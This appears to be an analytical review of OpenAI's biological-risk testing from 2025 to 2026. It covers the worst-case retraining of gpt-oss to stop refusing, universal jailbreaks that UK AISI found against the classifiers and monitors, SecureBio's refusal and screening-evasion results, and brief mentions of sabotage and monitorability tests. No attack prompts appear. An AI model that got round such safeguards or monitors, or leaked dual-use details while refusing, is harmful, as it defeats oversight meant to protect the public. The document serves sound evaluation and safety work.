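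OpenAI can put filters on ChatGPT because every request goes through its own servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without filters or oversight, modify it in any way, including retraining it to stop refusing, and pass it on, and OpenAI can't take it back. The research agenda *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the same difficulties.

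Testing only the released version would therefore have shown little about the risk. OpenAI had to find out how capable the model could become after a skilled attacker retrained it, the only situation for which its 2025 framework still mentions fine-tuning. The rating also mattered more than usual, because a High rating had meant extra safeguards for ChatGPT agent but would probably have prevented the release of gpt-oss, since OpenAI had no safeguard that would survive retraining.

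### How OpenAI trained a worst-case version

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI modified gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might. The assumed attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused, and then trained it further on web browsing and biology, partly with data that a novice probably couldn't have assembled. OpenAI did not release this version.

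OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and the paper report how the retrained model compared with human experts:

| Test | Human scores | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | about 20% | Above |
| Virology, single answer | 40% average | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (pooled) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 42% median, 54% threshold | Below both |
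| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

The model performed about as well as o3 on tacit knowledge and worse on the other tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that it had not reached High.

The low ProtocolQA score is weak support for this, since OpenAI later gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra a High rating even though both also missed the ProtocolQA threshold. TroubleshootingBench is better evidence, because those two models passed it comfortably and gpt-oss did not.

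SecureBio also tested the retrained model. The model did about as well as o3 on average across the four question sets that SecureBio had also used for ChatGPT agent. Because gpt-oss can't process images, the virology set was reduced to 101 questions, which left a margin of error of almost ten points either way. SecureBio also set practical design tasks and questioned the model by hand. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found the model less reliable than o3 and its answers less thorough.

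An attacker could therefore have turned gpt-oss into a model close to o3 in capability that didn't refuse requests. That was reassuring only if o3 was below High, and OpenAI's evidence for that had been thin. OpenAI had just rated ChatGPT agent, a slightly better model than o3, High as a precaution. It didn't take the same precaution with gpt-oss, even though it couldn't reverse the release if the rating proved wrong.

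The ruling was probably still right. In Active Site's trial, novices who used the leading models of mid-2025 did no better on the main measure than people without them, and gpt-oss was no stronger than those models. But OpenAI didn't have that result in August, and nobody in the trial used a model that an attacker had retrained for biology.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pointed out that the study did not consider what could happen if a well-funded biology start-up retrained the model heavily for legitimate work and then published its version. A malicious user could then start from a much more capable model without paying for the training.

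### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI also gave more weight than usual to how much the release would add to what people could already download. It compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most tests, at least one of them scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, the test most concerned with unpublished laboratory know-how. Both the original and the retrained gpt-oss did significantly better on it than all three rivals, so the release did add something in that area.

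OpenAI didn't retrain the rival models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss. With the same treatment they would probably have scored higher, so the comparison, if anything, overstates what gpt-oss added. But it also means the models already available were more dangerous than their scores suggest.

Timing also affected the result. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek, and SecureBio found the retrained version three to five points better than DeepSeek with web access. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and OpenAI relied on them to conclude that gpt-oss was not a significant advance. If OpenAI had released the same model before those two came out, the advance would have looked larger, though the model would have been no more dangerous.

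A comparison like this can justify each release in a series even if the small increases in risk add up to a dangerous level. Suppose High corresponds to 50% on some test and the best open model scores 38%. If each new release beats the last by three points, the fourth reaches 50%, yet every developer could truthfully say that it had added little. Wallace and colleagues warned of this themselves and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

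OpenAI also applied an absolute limit by requiring gpt-oss to be below High. That is the right protection against a gradual rise, but it works only if the limit stays fixed, and OpenAI hadn't published where it was.

### What the reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method before the release: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has studied how well AI agents can hack. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and results from a retrained o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model. They had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI then took their advice into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss.

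OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. In its review, METR did not give a second opinion on the rating, assess the model's overall abilities or say whether OpenAI should release it. METR published its summary in October, under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the text.

OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. These are the ones it described:

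| Recommendation | Adopted? | What OpenAI did, or why it declined |
|---|---|---|
| State the attacker's assumed resources | Yes | Described their computing power, expertise and data, and left detailed cost estimates for later |
| Explain the criteria for High and the role of ProtocolQA | Yes, by OpenAI's account; partly, by METR's | Said it judges all the evidence together, and that ProtocolQA measures error detection that its other tests miss |
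| Check the ProtocolQA results | Yes | Confirmed that the model never refused, and added a similar test whose protocols are not online |
| Train on material closer to ProtocolQA | Yes | Added protocols with deliberate errors to the training data |
| Show how scores change with more computing or attempts | Yes | Published graphs for biology and cybersecurity |
| Separate refusals from wrong answers | Yes | Reported results before and after removing refusals |
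| Update the virology test | Yes | Used SecureBio's final version, without the image questions, and gave human scores |
| Explain the human scores | Yes | Described the experts and the calculations |
| Check the training settings | Yes | Consulted colleagues and changed settings where necessary |
| Improve the set-up for agents | Yes, in cybersecurity | Had the model choose the best of several possible next steps |
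| Use best-of-several selection in all tests | No | Had tried it in part and expected little gain |
| Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High | No | Dropping it would leave a major gap, and wider changes to the criteria were out of scope |
| Measure what an open model adds where closed models refuse | No | Closed models rarely refuse the harmless stand-in questions, so the result would reveal little |

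The new protocol test was TroubleshootingBench, which became one of OpenAI's four tests for High. So the review had an effect well beyond gpt-oss.

OpenAI's case for declining best-of-several selection is reasonable for biology. Wallace and colleagues had tried a related method on the tacit-knowledge test, taking the most common of many answers, and it didn't raise the score. The third refusal is less convincing. If harmless questions can't show how an open model would help someone whose dangerous requests other models refuse, the questions are limited and the risk remains unmeasured.

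The dispute over ProtocolQA mattered most for the rating. METR noted that o3 had beaten the expert scores on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. If OpenAI had dropped it, o3 would have beaten experts on every test, and OpenAI would have found it hard to keep defending the rating. A reviewer had a fair point that ProtocolQA covers troubleshooting imperfectly. But OpenAI was right to keep it and add a second test, because removing it without a replacement would have changed the threshold just before a release.

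The model card and the paper differ on whether the 54% on ProtocolQA is the experts' consensus or the 80th-percentile score, so OpenAI explained its human scores less fully than the table suggests.

OpenAI also gave reasons for only three of the 11 recommendations it didn't act on. Those three were urgent, and the other eight recommendations are unpublished. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of METR's seven proposals for drawing out the model's abilities, but only two of its six proposals for additional tests. Without knowing what the other four tests were, outsiders can't judge whether those tests would have affected the rating.

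OpenAI's and METR's totals are also slightly inconsistent. METR says it submitted 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. That leaves only five of OpenAI's 22 recommendations for the other reviewers, but OpenAI's total of 12 urgent ones would require six more. METR also counts eight of its recommendations as implemented, while OpenAI counts nine, probably because METR considered the request for clear criteria only partly met.

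### The unpublished thresholds

METR asked which expert scores a model would have to exceed to be rated High, and why. OpenAI first answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised it again after reading the published paper, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

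Both answers can be true if the thresholds are only one input to the judgement. But registering a threshold in advance is meant to show that nobody moved it after seeing the results, and outsiders can't check this if only OpenAI can see the threshold. METR preferred published thresholds that stay fixed from one model to the next. As a compromise, it suggested that OpenAI could revise them regularly if it told the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

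OpenAI only partly answered METR's question in its 2026 system cards, because it gave thresholds without saying how many of them a model has to pass.

### After the release

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, responded with a forum post, *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*. Greenblatt praised the outside review and found the choice of experts reasonable, but thought the tests didn't rule out High. Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 25% that gpt-oss would in retrospect meet OpenAI's definition of High, and 35% for o3. Greenblatt also argued that the total risk from models at this level matters more than the small difference between one open model and the next.

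Greenblatt guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths in expectation through bioterrorism, but tentatively supported it because open models help safety research and might save more lives in the long run. The post gives no calculation for the death toll, so the figure mainly shows how much harm a supporter of the release thought possible. Support for publishing the weights is compatible with accepting OpenAI's test scores but doubting its risk rating.

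A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that the risk was close to zero because gpt-oss was much weaker than its scores suggested. The commenter said it ranked below o4-mini and the largest Qwen models in outside tests on private or unusual questions, and often made things up. OpenAI's own results partly support this. On a set of questions about people, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers 49% of the time, compared with 36% for o4-mini. Greenblatt agreed that the model might be less capable than it looked. False answers would particularly hinder a novice, who couldn't recognise them, but an attacker with web access could check some of them.

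Another disagreement concerned keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data, the one safeguard that stays with downloaded weights. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biosecurity material and roughly halved several other biology datasets. But it found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had the full amount of biology data. Greenblatt suspected that the filtering had done very little, since effective filtering should have lowered virology scores in particular.

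Wallace and colleagues found the same result somewhat reassuring because it suggested that an attacker might gain little by training the model on more biology. That inference is weak because halving the amount of ordinary biology data is different from removing the most dangerous documents, and they concede that restoring the removed material could increase the model's abilities.

Open models have improved a great deal since then. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* estimated that they were about four months behind closed models in general ability. If biology has followed the same pattern, people can now download models that match the first ones OpenAI rated High. Comparing a new open model with those already available would then show little added risk, even if the new model were rated High.

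OpenAI's framework should still prevent such a release, because a High model needs working safeguards and users can strip them from downloaded weights. The clause about rivals that release dangerous models would not easily allow it either, since OpenAI would have to keep its own safeguards more protective than theirs. By July 2026, OpenAI was rating even the smaller GPT-5.6 models High, and the releases it listed between 22 September and 4 November 2026 include no open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues had expected that even small open models might reach High, and wrote that developers would then probably need new methods, such as ways to stop users from retraining a model for dangerous tasks.

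## What the US and British institutes tested after o1

For their joint report on o1, the two government institutes tested what the model could do. By mid-2025, their best-documented work on OpenAI's biological risk was a British effort to break through the company's safeguards. It is fair to say that UK AISI had moved from measuring capability to attacking safeguards in 2025, but CAISI was still testing biological capability in 2026.

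### The attacks on ChatGPT agent's safeguards

UK AISI began looking for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's models in May 2025, two months before OpenAI first rated a model High in biology. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on most harmful requests in a field. The team, which included specialists in attacking AI systems and in biosecurity, started with o3 and an early version of the safeguards that OpenAI was preparing for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI reported in the agent's system card that the team found seven universal jailbreaks over four rounds of testing, and that all seven also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI had patched all of them by the agent's release but had not yet given the institute the updated system for further testing.

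OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks because it expects that an attacker would need a model's help many times, over weeks or months. If someone needed 20 dangerous answers and the filters had an 84% chance of blocking each one, the share of hard examples that OpenAI's second filter caught, they would block about 17. Each block would also give OpenAI another chance to notice the account. A universal jailbreak weakens this protection because a method that works on one request will probably work on the other 19.

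The institute had much more help than a criminal would. According to *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI's September 2025 account of both partnerships, the company gave the testers its internal policy on biological misuse and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. They could also read the private reasoning of the monitoring models that decide what to block. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that the testers could study others separately, and it disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

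The count of seven therefore doesn't indicate how many jailbreaks an ordinary attacker would find, and it isn't a full count of the weaknesses. For ChatGPT agent, the testers used questions that OpenAI had supplied, so they could show that the safeguards failed to enforce OpenAI's policy but were less likely to discover dangers that the policy itself overlooked.

By the time OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, UK AISI had submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and the two teams were meeting about once a week. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product's configuration, how it enforced its rules, or how it trained its classifiers. It also kept a set of the institute's universal jailbreaks to test its monitors, which is useful, although a monitor that stops known attacks may still miss new ones.

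OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the full system substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished. OpenAI had some evidence that its bans work, because when it put two days of traffic from its own hired testers through the normal review process, staff banned every tester who was active. But those testers were attacking as hard as they could, and a patient attacker would be harder to spot.

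CAISI also had early access to prototypes of the agent to test its biological safeguards. Neither the system card nor OpenAI's September account gives a result from that work. The CAISI result that OpenAI did publish was serious, but it was about product security, not whether the model could help someone make a weapon. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of a user's session and impersonate them on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

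### A known gap in GPT-5

Both institutes tested GPT-5's safeguards and, according to OpenAI's card for the model, its capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. CAISI evaluated these capabilities under a newly signed agreement that covers testing before and after release. The institutes may have had evidence on chemical weapons, which OpenAI's own tests don't cover, but the card includes none of their capability results in biology or chemistry.

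The card does include UK AISI's findings on safeguards. The institute found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's trained refusals without making it less capable. OpenAI's separate monitor flagged the resulting answers in all but one case. That exception got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still patching it at the model's release.

OpenAI argued that anyone developing this jailbreak would have triggered numerous flags and eventually been banned. That argument is reasonable for whoever develops the jailbreak but weaker for anyone who receives the finished method, since they can skip the trial and error that sets off the flags. OpenAI also scans conversations separately for misuse and might catch such a person that way, but it didn't say how likely this was.

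FAR.AI, a private AI safety research organisation, tested the same model and didn't find a comparable gap. It spent 80 hours over one week attacking GPT-5 through the interface that OpenAI sells to developers. It found one possible route past the monitoring, but the model's answers were much worse when testers used it. UK AISI's inside knowledge and longer involvement probably explain much of the difference, although its testers may simply have been more skilled. If inside knowledge was the reason, the gap was less dangerous in practice than UK AISI's result suggested.

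### What a jailbreak can show about a rating

A safeguard test measures whether a user can extract information that a model is meant to withhold. It doesn't measure whether that information would enable a novice to make a weapon, which is what the High rating is about.

Weak safeguards on a model rated High and a rating that is too low are different problems that need different remedies. Once OpenAI rates a model High, it treats the model as dangerous, has people looking for flaws in the safeguards, and can often fix them quickly. But its framework doesn't require High safeguards for a dangerous model that it has rated too low. An institute may then find few safeguards to attack, and only a capability test could reveal the mistake.

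Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, so an attacker who gets past the safeguards gets a weaker assistant. UK AISI found that its jailbreaks of GPT-5's refusals did not make the answers worse. One of them also evaded the monitor. Anyone who used it would have had the model's full capabilities, so the danger depended entirely on how capable GPT-5 was.

OpenAI later reversed its judgement, concluding in an appendix of 17 March 2026 to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that GPT-5 "in fact did not reach High capability in biology". Its main evidence was Active Site's laboratory trial, which had found no significant benefit for novices. If OpenAI is right, the gap it was still patching in August 2025 exposed much less than it seemed to at the time, which safeguard testing could not have shown.

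OpenAI called the trial "compelling evidence", which is too strong. GPT-5 became available to participants only partway through, and the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The conclusion itself is probably right, and OpenAI's written tests also support it. In the appendix, OpenAI gives GPT-5's scores on the four tests it now uses for High:

| Test | GPT-5 | Indicative threshold in the 2026 cards |
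|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 41.9% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 36.7% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 74.3% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 32.8% | 36.4% |

GPT-5 passed only the virology test. OpenAI used the new conclusion to rate a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, below High, on the grounds that its biology scores were close to GPT-5's. OpenAI kept the High rating for its later, more capable models.

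This revision helps show why publishing the government tests of GPT-5's capability would have been valuable. If either institute had evidence on how much the model could help a novice, publishing it would have let readers compare it with OpenAI's precautionary rating in August, instead of waiting for a trial that came out the next year.

### What OpenAI disclosed for each model

This table shows which work by the institutes OpenAI reported for five releases up to July 2026.

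| Model | Biological capability | Biological safeguards | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | None disclosed | Both had access for testing; only UK AISI's results published | CAISI: product security |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Both tested; no results published | Both tested; only UK AISI's results published | Both: cybersecurity |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | None disclosed | None disclosed | None disclosed |
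| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | CAISI tested; brief result published | None disclosed | Both: cybersecurity |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | None disclosed | Unclear; UK AISI's published results are on cybersecurity | UK AISI: cybersecurity, sabotage and monitoring |

Both institutes kept testing capability after o1, so the apparent shift to safeguards mostly reflects what OpenAI published. Both tested GPT-5's capability, and CAISI tested GPT-5.5's as well. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had been evaluating its models in chemistry and biology for more than a year. UK AISI did begin attacking the biological safeguards, which was new work, but it had already withheld its biology findings from the o1 report.

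An empty cell doesn't prove that no testing took place. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names both institutes among the government organisations the company has worked closely with on biosecurity, and they could have tested GPT-5.4 without OpenAI mentioning it. The card for that model names two other outside testers, the security company Irregular and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, but neither tested biology. The public therefore has only OpenAI's own biology results for a model the company rated High in that area.

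### CAISI's test of GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports the only capability result in the table. CAISI had access to a version close to the released model and another that refused less often. With other parts of the US government, it tested whether the models could give technical help to biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. The testing "did not indicate a broad increase" in such capabilities compared with a version of GPT-5 without trained refusals.

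At first sight, this conflicts with OpenAI's ratings. OpenAI had decided in March that GPT-5 was below High. CAISI then found no broad increase over GPT-5, yet OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High.

Part of the answer is that CAISI studied help to experts, while High is about novices. A model could get much better at helping a beginner fix a failed experiment without telling an expert anything new. OpenAI's own tests give some support for this. On TroubleshootingBench, GPT-5 scored 32.8%, which is below the threshold, and GPT-5.5 scored above 48%, which is well above it. CAISI may also have seen increases in a few areas, which the word "broad" doesn't rule out. OpenAI gives no scores from CAISI's tests and doesn't say how many scenarios there were.

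CAISI's result is more relevant to the Critical level, which does cover help to experts. It is mildly reassuring there, because a model close to Critical should probably have been noticeably more useful to experts than GPT-5 was. But like most of the o1 results, it compares two models, so finding no broad change is good news only if GPT-5 was itself of little use to experts. The trial that led OpenAI to lower its view of GPT-5 doesn't show whether that was the case, because the participants were beginners.

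### UK AISI turns to cybersecurity

UK AISI's published work on the 2026 models was mostly about cybersecurity. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

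UK AISI's testing of GPT-5.6 followed much the same pattern. The institute again had the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the monitor's reasoning, and this time it could also see immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and they didn't seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the ones it knew about before launch, but reports in the card that the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

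These results are somewhat relevant to biology because OpenAI monitors biology and cybersecurity with the same basic two-filter design. The biological version may be stronger. On OpenAI's difficult test examples, the GPT-5.6 monitors caught 94.8% of the dangerous biological cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. But the two sets of examples are different, and neither figure measures how well the monitors would catch attacks designed specifically to defeat them.

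Four private organisations did attempt such attacks on GPT-5.6, in biology as well as cybersecurity. They worked for more than a month with similar inside access, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. Their tests are meaningful evidence, but OpenAI doesn't report how many universal jailbreaks they found in biology or how long each one took. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether the biological safeguards are much harder to break than in 2025, or whether a skilled team could still break them in an afternoon, as UK AISI did with the cybersecurity safeguards.

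The institute also examined whether GPT-5.6 would sabotage safety research and how easily people could monitor its reasoning. In September, it studied how easily people could monitor GPT-6 Astra. These tests cover how a model behaves when it pursues a task and have almost no bearing on whether it could help a person make a biological weapon.

### Advice that OpenAI can decline

Both institutes work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, and neither can block a release. UK AISI found a way past every safeguard on GPT-5, and OpenAI released the model while still working on the fix. This may have been a sensible decision, given how much inside help the institute had, but OpenAI made it alone, judging that the remaining risk was acceptable.

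Most of what the public knows about this work also comes from OpenAI's own accounts. The company has published unflattering findings, including the full bypass of GPT-5 and the institute's expectation of more jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The bigger problem is that it gives so little detail about biology. The GPT-5.5 card reports UK AISI's cybersecurity results with success rates, margins of error and comparisons with earlier models, but covers CAISI's biological finding in one sentence.

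The institutes have a good reason to say less about biology, because a detailed account of where a model helps could help an attacker, but that doesn't justify leaving out everything. The US institute published detailed scores on harmless laboratory questions for o1, and it could do the same for current models without revealing anything about its national security scenarios. The report on o1, a model from 2024, is still the most detailed account from either government of what an OpenAI model can do in biology.

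## SecureBio's four pre-release reports of 2026

SecureBio has published much more than either government about what OpenAI's 2026 models can do in biology. It tested four flagship models before general release: GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 Sol in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI rated all four High, so new evidence of capability could change the rating only by raising it to Critical. Evidence about safeguards is more immediately useful, because OpenAI may release a High model only if its safeguards are good enough.

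### How SecureBio examines a model

SecureBio starts with written knowledge tests: the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), its counterparts on molecular biology and human pathogens, and World-Class Biology. The last has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The model writes its own answers, and graders mark them against lists of points that an answer must include or avoid.

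Experts with PhD-level training provide human scores for comparison, though each usually answers only some of the questions. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 beat every expert on all four tests, except for one person who had answered only two World-Class Biology questions. The comparison is therefore of little use for later models, and only their raw scores can show whether they have improved.

Agent tasks test whether a model can use software to finish a long piece of work. In ReproBAIT, the model has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from its scientific paper. ABLE has nine tasks that make up a protein-design project, from planning to choosing the best candidates. Advanced Screening Evasion measures whether an agent could defeat the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders.

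SecureBio also measures refusals with BioTIER, a set of prompts, some of which a model should decline and some of which it should answer, and has its own scientists question the model by hand. Three biologists with PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5.

OpenAI switched off its biological classifiers for the capability tests, but GPT-5.5 itself could still refuse requests. For the three later models, SecureBio also had a helpful-only version, which it calls "railfree".

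### Virology improved while rarer knowledge did not

This table shows the main scores. The GPT-6 Astra scores come from OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's work, and they match SecureBio's later report wherever both give a figure.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT) | 52.0% | 53.5% | 57.8% | about 61% |
| Human pathogens | 64.7% | 66.5% | 65.9% | Slightly higher |
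| Molecular biology | 56.2% | 60.0% | Not in OpenAI's summary | Lower |
| World-Class Biology | 53.2% | 67.6% | 61.6% | Lower |
| Screening evasion, helpful-only version | No comparable score | 72.6% | 72.8% | 69.8% |

The virology test is the only one in the table on which each model scored higher than the one before. o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025, so OpenAI's models gained about eight points over the next year and another nine in the seven months after that. Some of the gains were small, such as the difference of about five questions out of 322 between GPT-5.5 and Sol. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra each scored about the same on the shortcut-resistant VCT-v2 as on the original test.

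On World-Class Biology, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra scored six points lower than Sol, and SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower still. When SecureBio repeated the test with GPT-5.5, the margin of error was less than one point, so the six-point drop is too large to be random variation between runs. But it amounts to only about six questions, which is too few to show that the model knows less about rare biology in general.

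The newer models may also have lost marks by giving concise answers that left out required points they knew. SecureBio's biologists noticed that GPT-5.5 was often more succinct than GPT-5.4, which had scored four points higher on this test. This explanation is a guess, but SecureBio could check it by asking the newer models for longer answers.

The screening-evasion scores hardly changed. SecureBio questioned how practical the best results would be for a real attacker, so even a score above 70% doesn't show that a model could help someone obtain dangerous DNA.

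Progress was clearer on agent tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reports that Astra was the first model SecureBio had tested that could generate usable protein designs within the task's limits on time and computing power. GPT-5.5 had handled the biology in such tasks well but sometimes failed because of simple coding errors, such as wrong indentation.

### Why one model has several scores

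A ReproBAIT score is the share of the original tool's performance that the model's copy achieves. If the published tool scores 0.80 on some measure and the copy scores 0.68, the ReproBAIT score is 85%. A score above 100% means the copy beat the original, as GPT-6.2 Astra's did on some tasks. The model's scores ranged from 77.9% to 106.6%.

GPT-5.6 Sol has three different ReproBAIT scores. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol recovered 82% of the published performance on average. OpenAI's July card reported 85%, but for the helpful-only version. In September, OpenAI reported 69% for Sol and 83% for Astra "across the same six tasks".

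Astra scored 83% on the six tasks, and Sol scored 69% on the same ones. The 85% on Sol's own card isn't comparable, because the six tasks must have been harder for Sol than the earlier set, or the scoring must have changed. OpenAI says that Astra's 83% is from the helpful-only version but doesn't say which version of Sol scored 69%. If it was the ordinary one, refusals could explain part of the gap.

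A similar problem affects GPT-5.5's score on World-Class Biology, which is 53.2% in SecureBio's April report but 59.7% in OpenAI's July card. Sol's improvement is therefore either 15 points or nine, depending on which score is the right baseline. Refusals can't account for the difference, because GPT-5.5 refused 4.9% of the questions and excluding them would raise 53.2% to 56% at most. The most likely explanation is that SecureBio tested an unfinished version in April and the released one later, as OpenAI had said it planned to do. Neither SecureBio's summary nor OpenAI's explains the change.

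OpenAI's July card also lists a score of 68.4% on human pathogens, the best from any version of Sol that SecureBio tested. The September card lists 66.5% for Sol. The lower figure is probably fairer to compare with Astra's score, which comes from a single version.

Even on the VCT, GPT-6 Astra has several defensible scores:

| Who ran the test | How refusals count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | As wrong answers | 55.8% |
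| SecureBio | Left out | 57.8% |
| OpenAI | Left out (calculated from the other two OpenAI scores) | about 60% |
| OpenAI | As correct answers | 63.1% |

The whole range is wider than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so scores from different documents are a poor guide to progress unless the version, questions and treatment of refusals all match.

### When a model refuses many questions

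SecureBio usually reports refusal-corrected scores, which are the share of correct answers among the questions the model agreed to answer. These scores are sensible when a model refuses a few questions at random but misleading when it refuses many, because nobody knows how it would have done on the questions it refused.

Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions it answers right. Its real ability on the full test could be anywhere in these ranges:

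| Share refused | If it would have got all of those wrong | If it would have got all of those right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% | 62% |
| 16% | 50% | 66% |
| 35% | 39% | 74% |
| 90% | 6% | 96% |

These refusal rates are realistic. GPT-5.5 refused about 5% of the questions in World-Class Biology, and GPT-5.4 refused about 16%. On the human pathogens test, GPT-5.4 refused 35%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90%. Both had higher corrected scores than GPT-5.5 on that test, but Opus 4's score is based on less than a tenth of the questions. SecureBio marks such results as unreliable on its charts.

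It is hard to predict whether the corrected score is too high or too low. A model presumably refuses the questions that look most dangerous. If those are also the hardest, the score is too high, and if the model's training covered those subjects especially well, the score is too low. Either way, the score mostly reflects answers to the less sensitive questions, although the sensitive ones matter more for the rating.

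SecureBio could have avoided this problem by using its helpful-only versions, but the knowledge scores it highlights for the two Astra models come from versions that could still refuse. That makes little difference when refusals are rare, and SecureBio recorded none for GPT-5.5 on the VCT.

### Refusals that contained part of the answer

Both ways of correcting for refusals assume that a model gives no help when it refuses, but GPT-5.5 sometimes helped anyway. On the protein-design tasks, it often refused and then offered a safer alternative that met some of the original requirements. When asked to choose a design tool for a dual-use purpose (one that could serve either research or a weapon), it declined but then named several suitable tools, including a correct answer.

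On the planning task, the model refused at some point in every run but still earned points. SecureBio excluded all runs with refusals from the corrected score, so the planning task had no corrected score. Sometimes the model refused but kept using its tools and finished the task. SecureBio saw similar behaviour in its other agent tests and in its biologists' conversations with the model, where the safer replies occasionally included dual-use information.

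Refusal rates can therefore overstate how often a model withholds help. If a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests but gives useful hints in a fifth of those refusals, it fully withholds help only 72% of the time. A better measure would grade what the user could learn from the whole reply, whether or not it begins with a refusal.

The leaks were less serious than they may sound. For this assessment, OpenAI had turned off classifiers that might have blocked many of the replies. The model also usually kept to general concepts and withheld practical detail. SecureBio thought this probably limited how much the replies helped novices, who need the detail most, but might still give experienced people useful direction.

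SecureBio also got past some of GPT-5.5's refusals without a concerted effort. It hadn't set out to test resistance to jailbreaks, so it couldn't say how well the safeguards would work against a determined user.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the 66% refusal rate

BioTIER was meant to find such weaknesses more systematically. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes three groups of prompts. The first asks for information that models should withhold from everyone. The second has 149 prompts about dual-use research, which models should discuss with verified researchers but not with the general public. The third has 144 harmless prompts, which models should always answer even though some resemble dangerous requests. SecureBio has used BioTIER to compare 52 models from ten developers.

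After OpenAI released Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations in June, SecureBio used BioTIER to assess the model's safeguards. Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. The best models refused more than 90%, using both trained refusals and separate filters.

Sol answered a third of high-risk requests, which is a lot for a model rated High. How bad this is depends on which requests they were, and SecureBio doesn't specify in its summary whether "high-risk" includes the dual-use group. BioTIER had 542 prompts in April, which would put about 249 in the group to withhold from everyone and 398 in that group and the dual-use group combined. If the 66% covers both groups, a model that refused all 249 of the worst prompts but answered every dual-use one would score only 63%. Without separate scores for the two groups, it is unclear whether Sol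 refused nearly all of the worst prompts or answered a third of those too.

OpenAI's own results for Sol look much better. Without the classifiers, the model gave a safe response to 94.3% of severe biological prompts and 91.1% of dual-use ones. In a separate test, the monitoring system flagged 94.8% of the dangerous cases. The two organisations' results for harmless requests are almost identical, with OpenAI reporting 98.9%.

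The disagreement is probably partly about what counts as a safe reply. OpenAI counts a reply as safe if it complies with the company's policy, even if the model partly answers the question. SecureBio counts refusals of prompts that its own experts think a model should decline. A general answer to a dual-use question could therefore pass OpenAI's test and fail SecureBio's. That would explain some of the gap, but the gap would still matter, because OpenAI would be allowing the public some information that SecureBio thinks only verified researchers should get.

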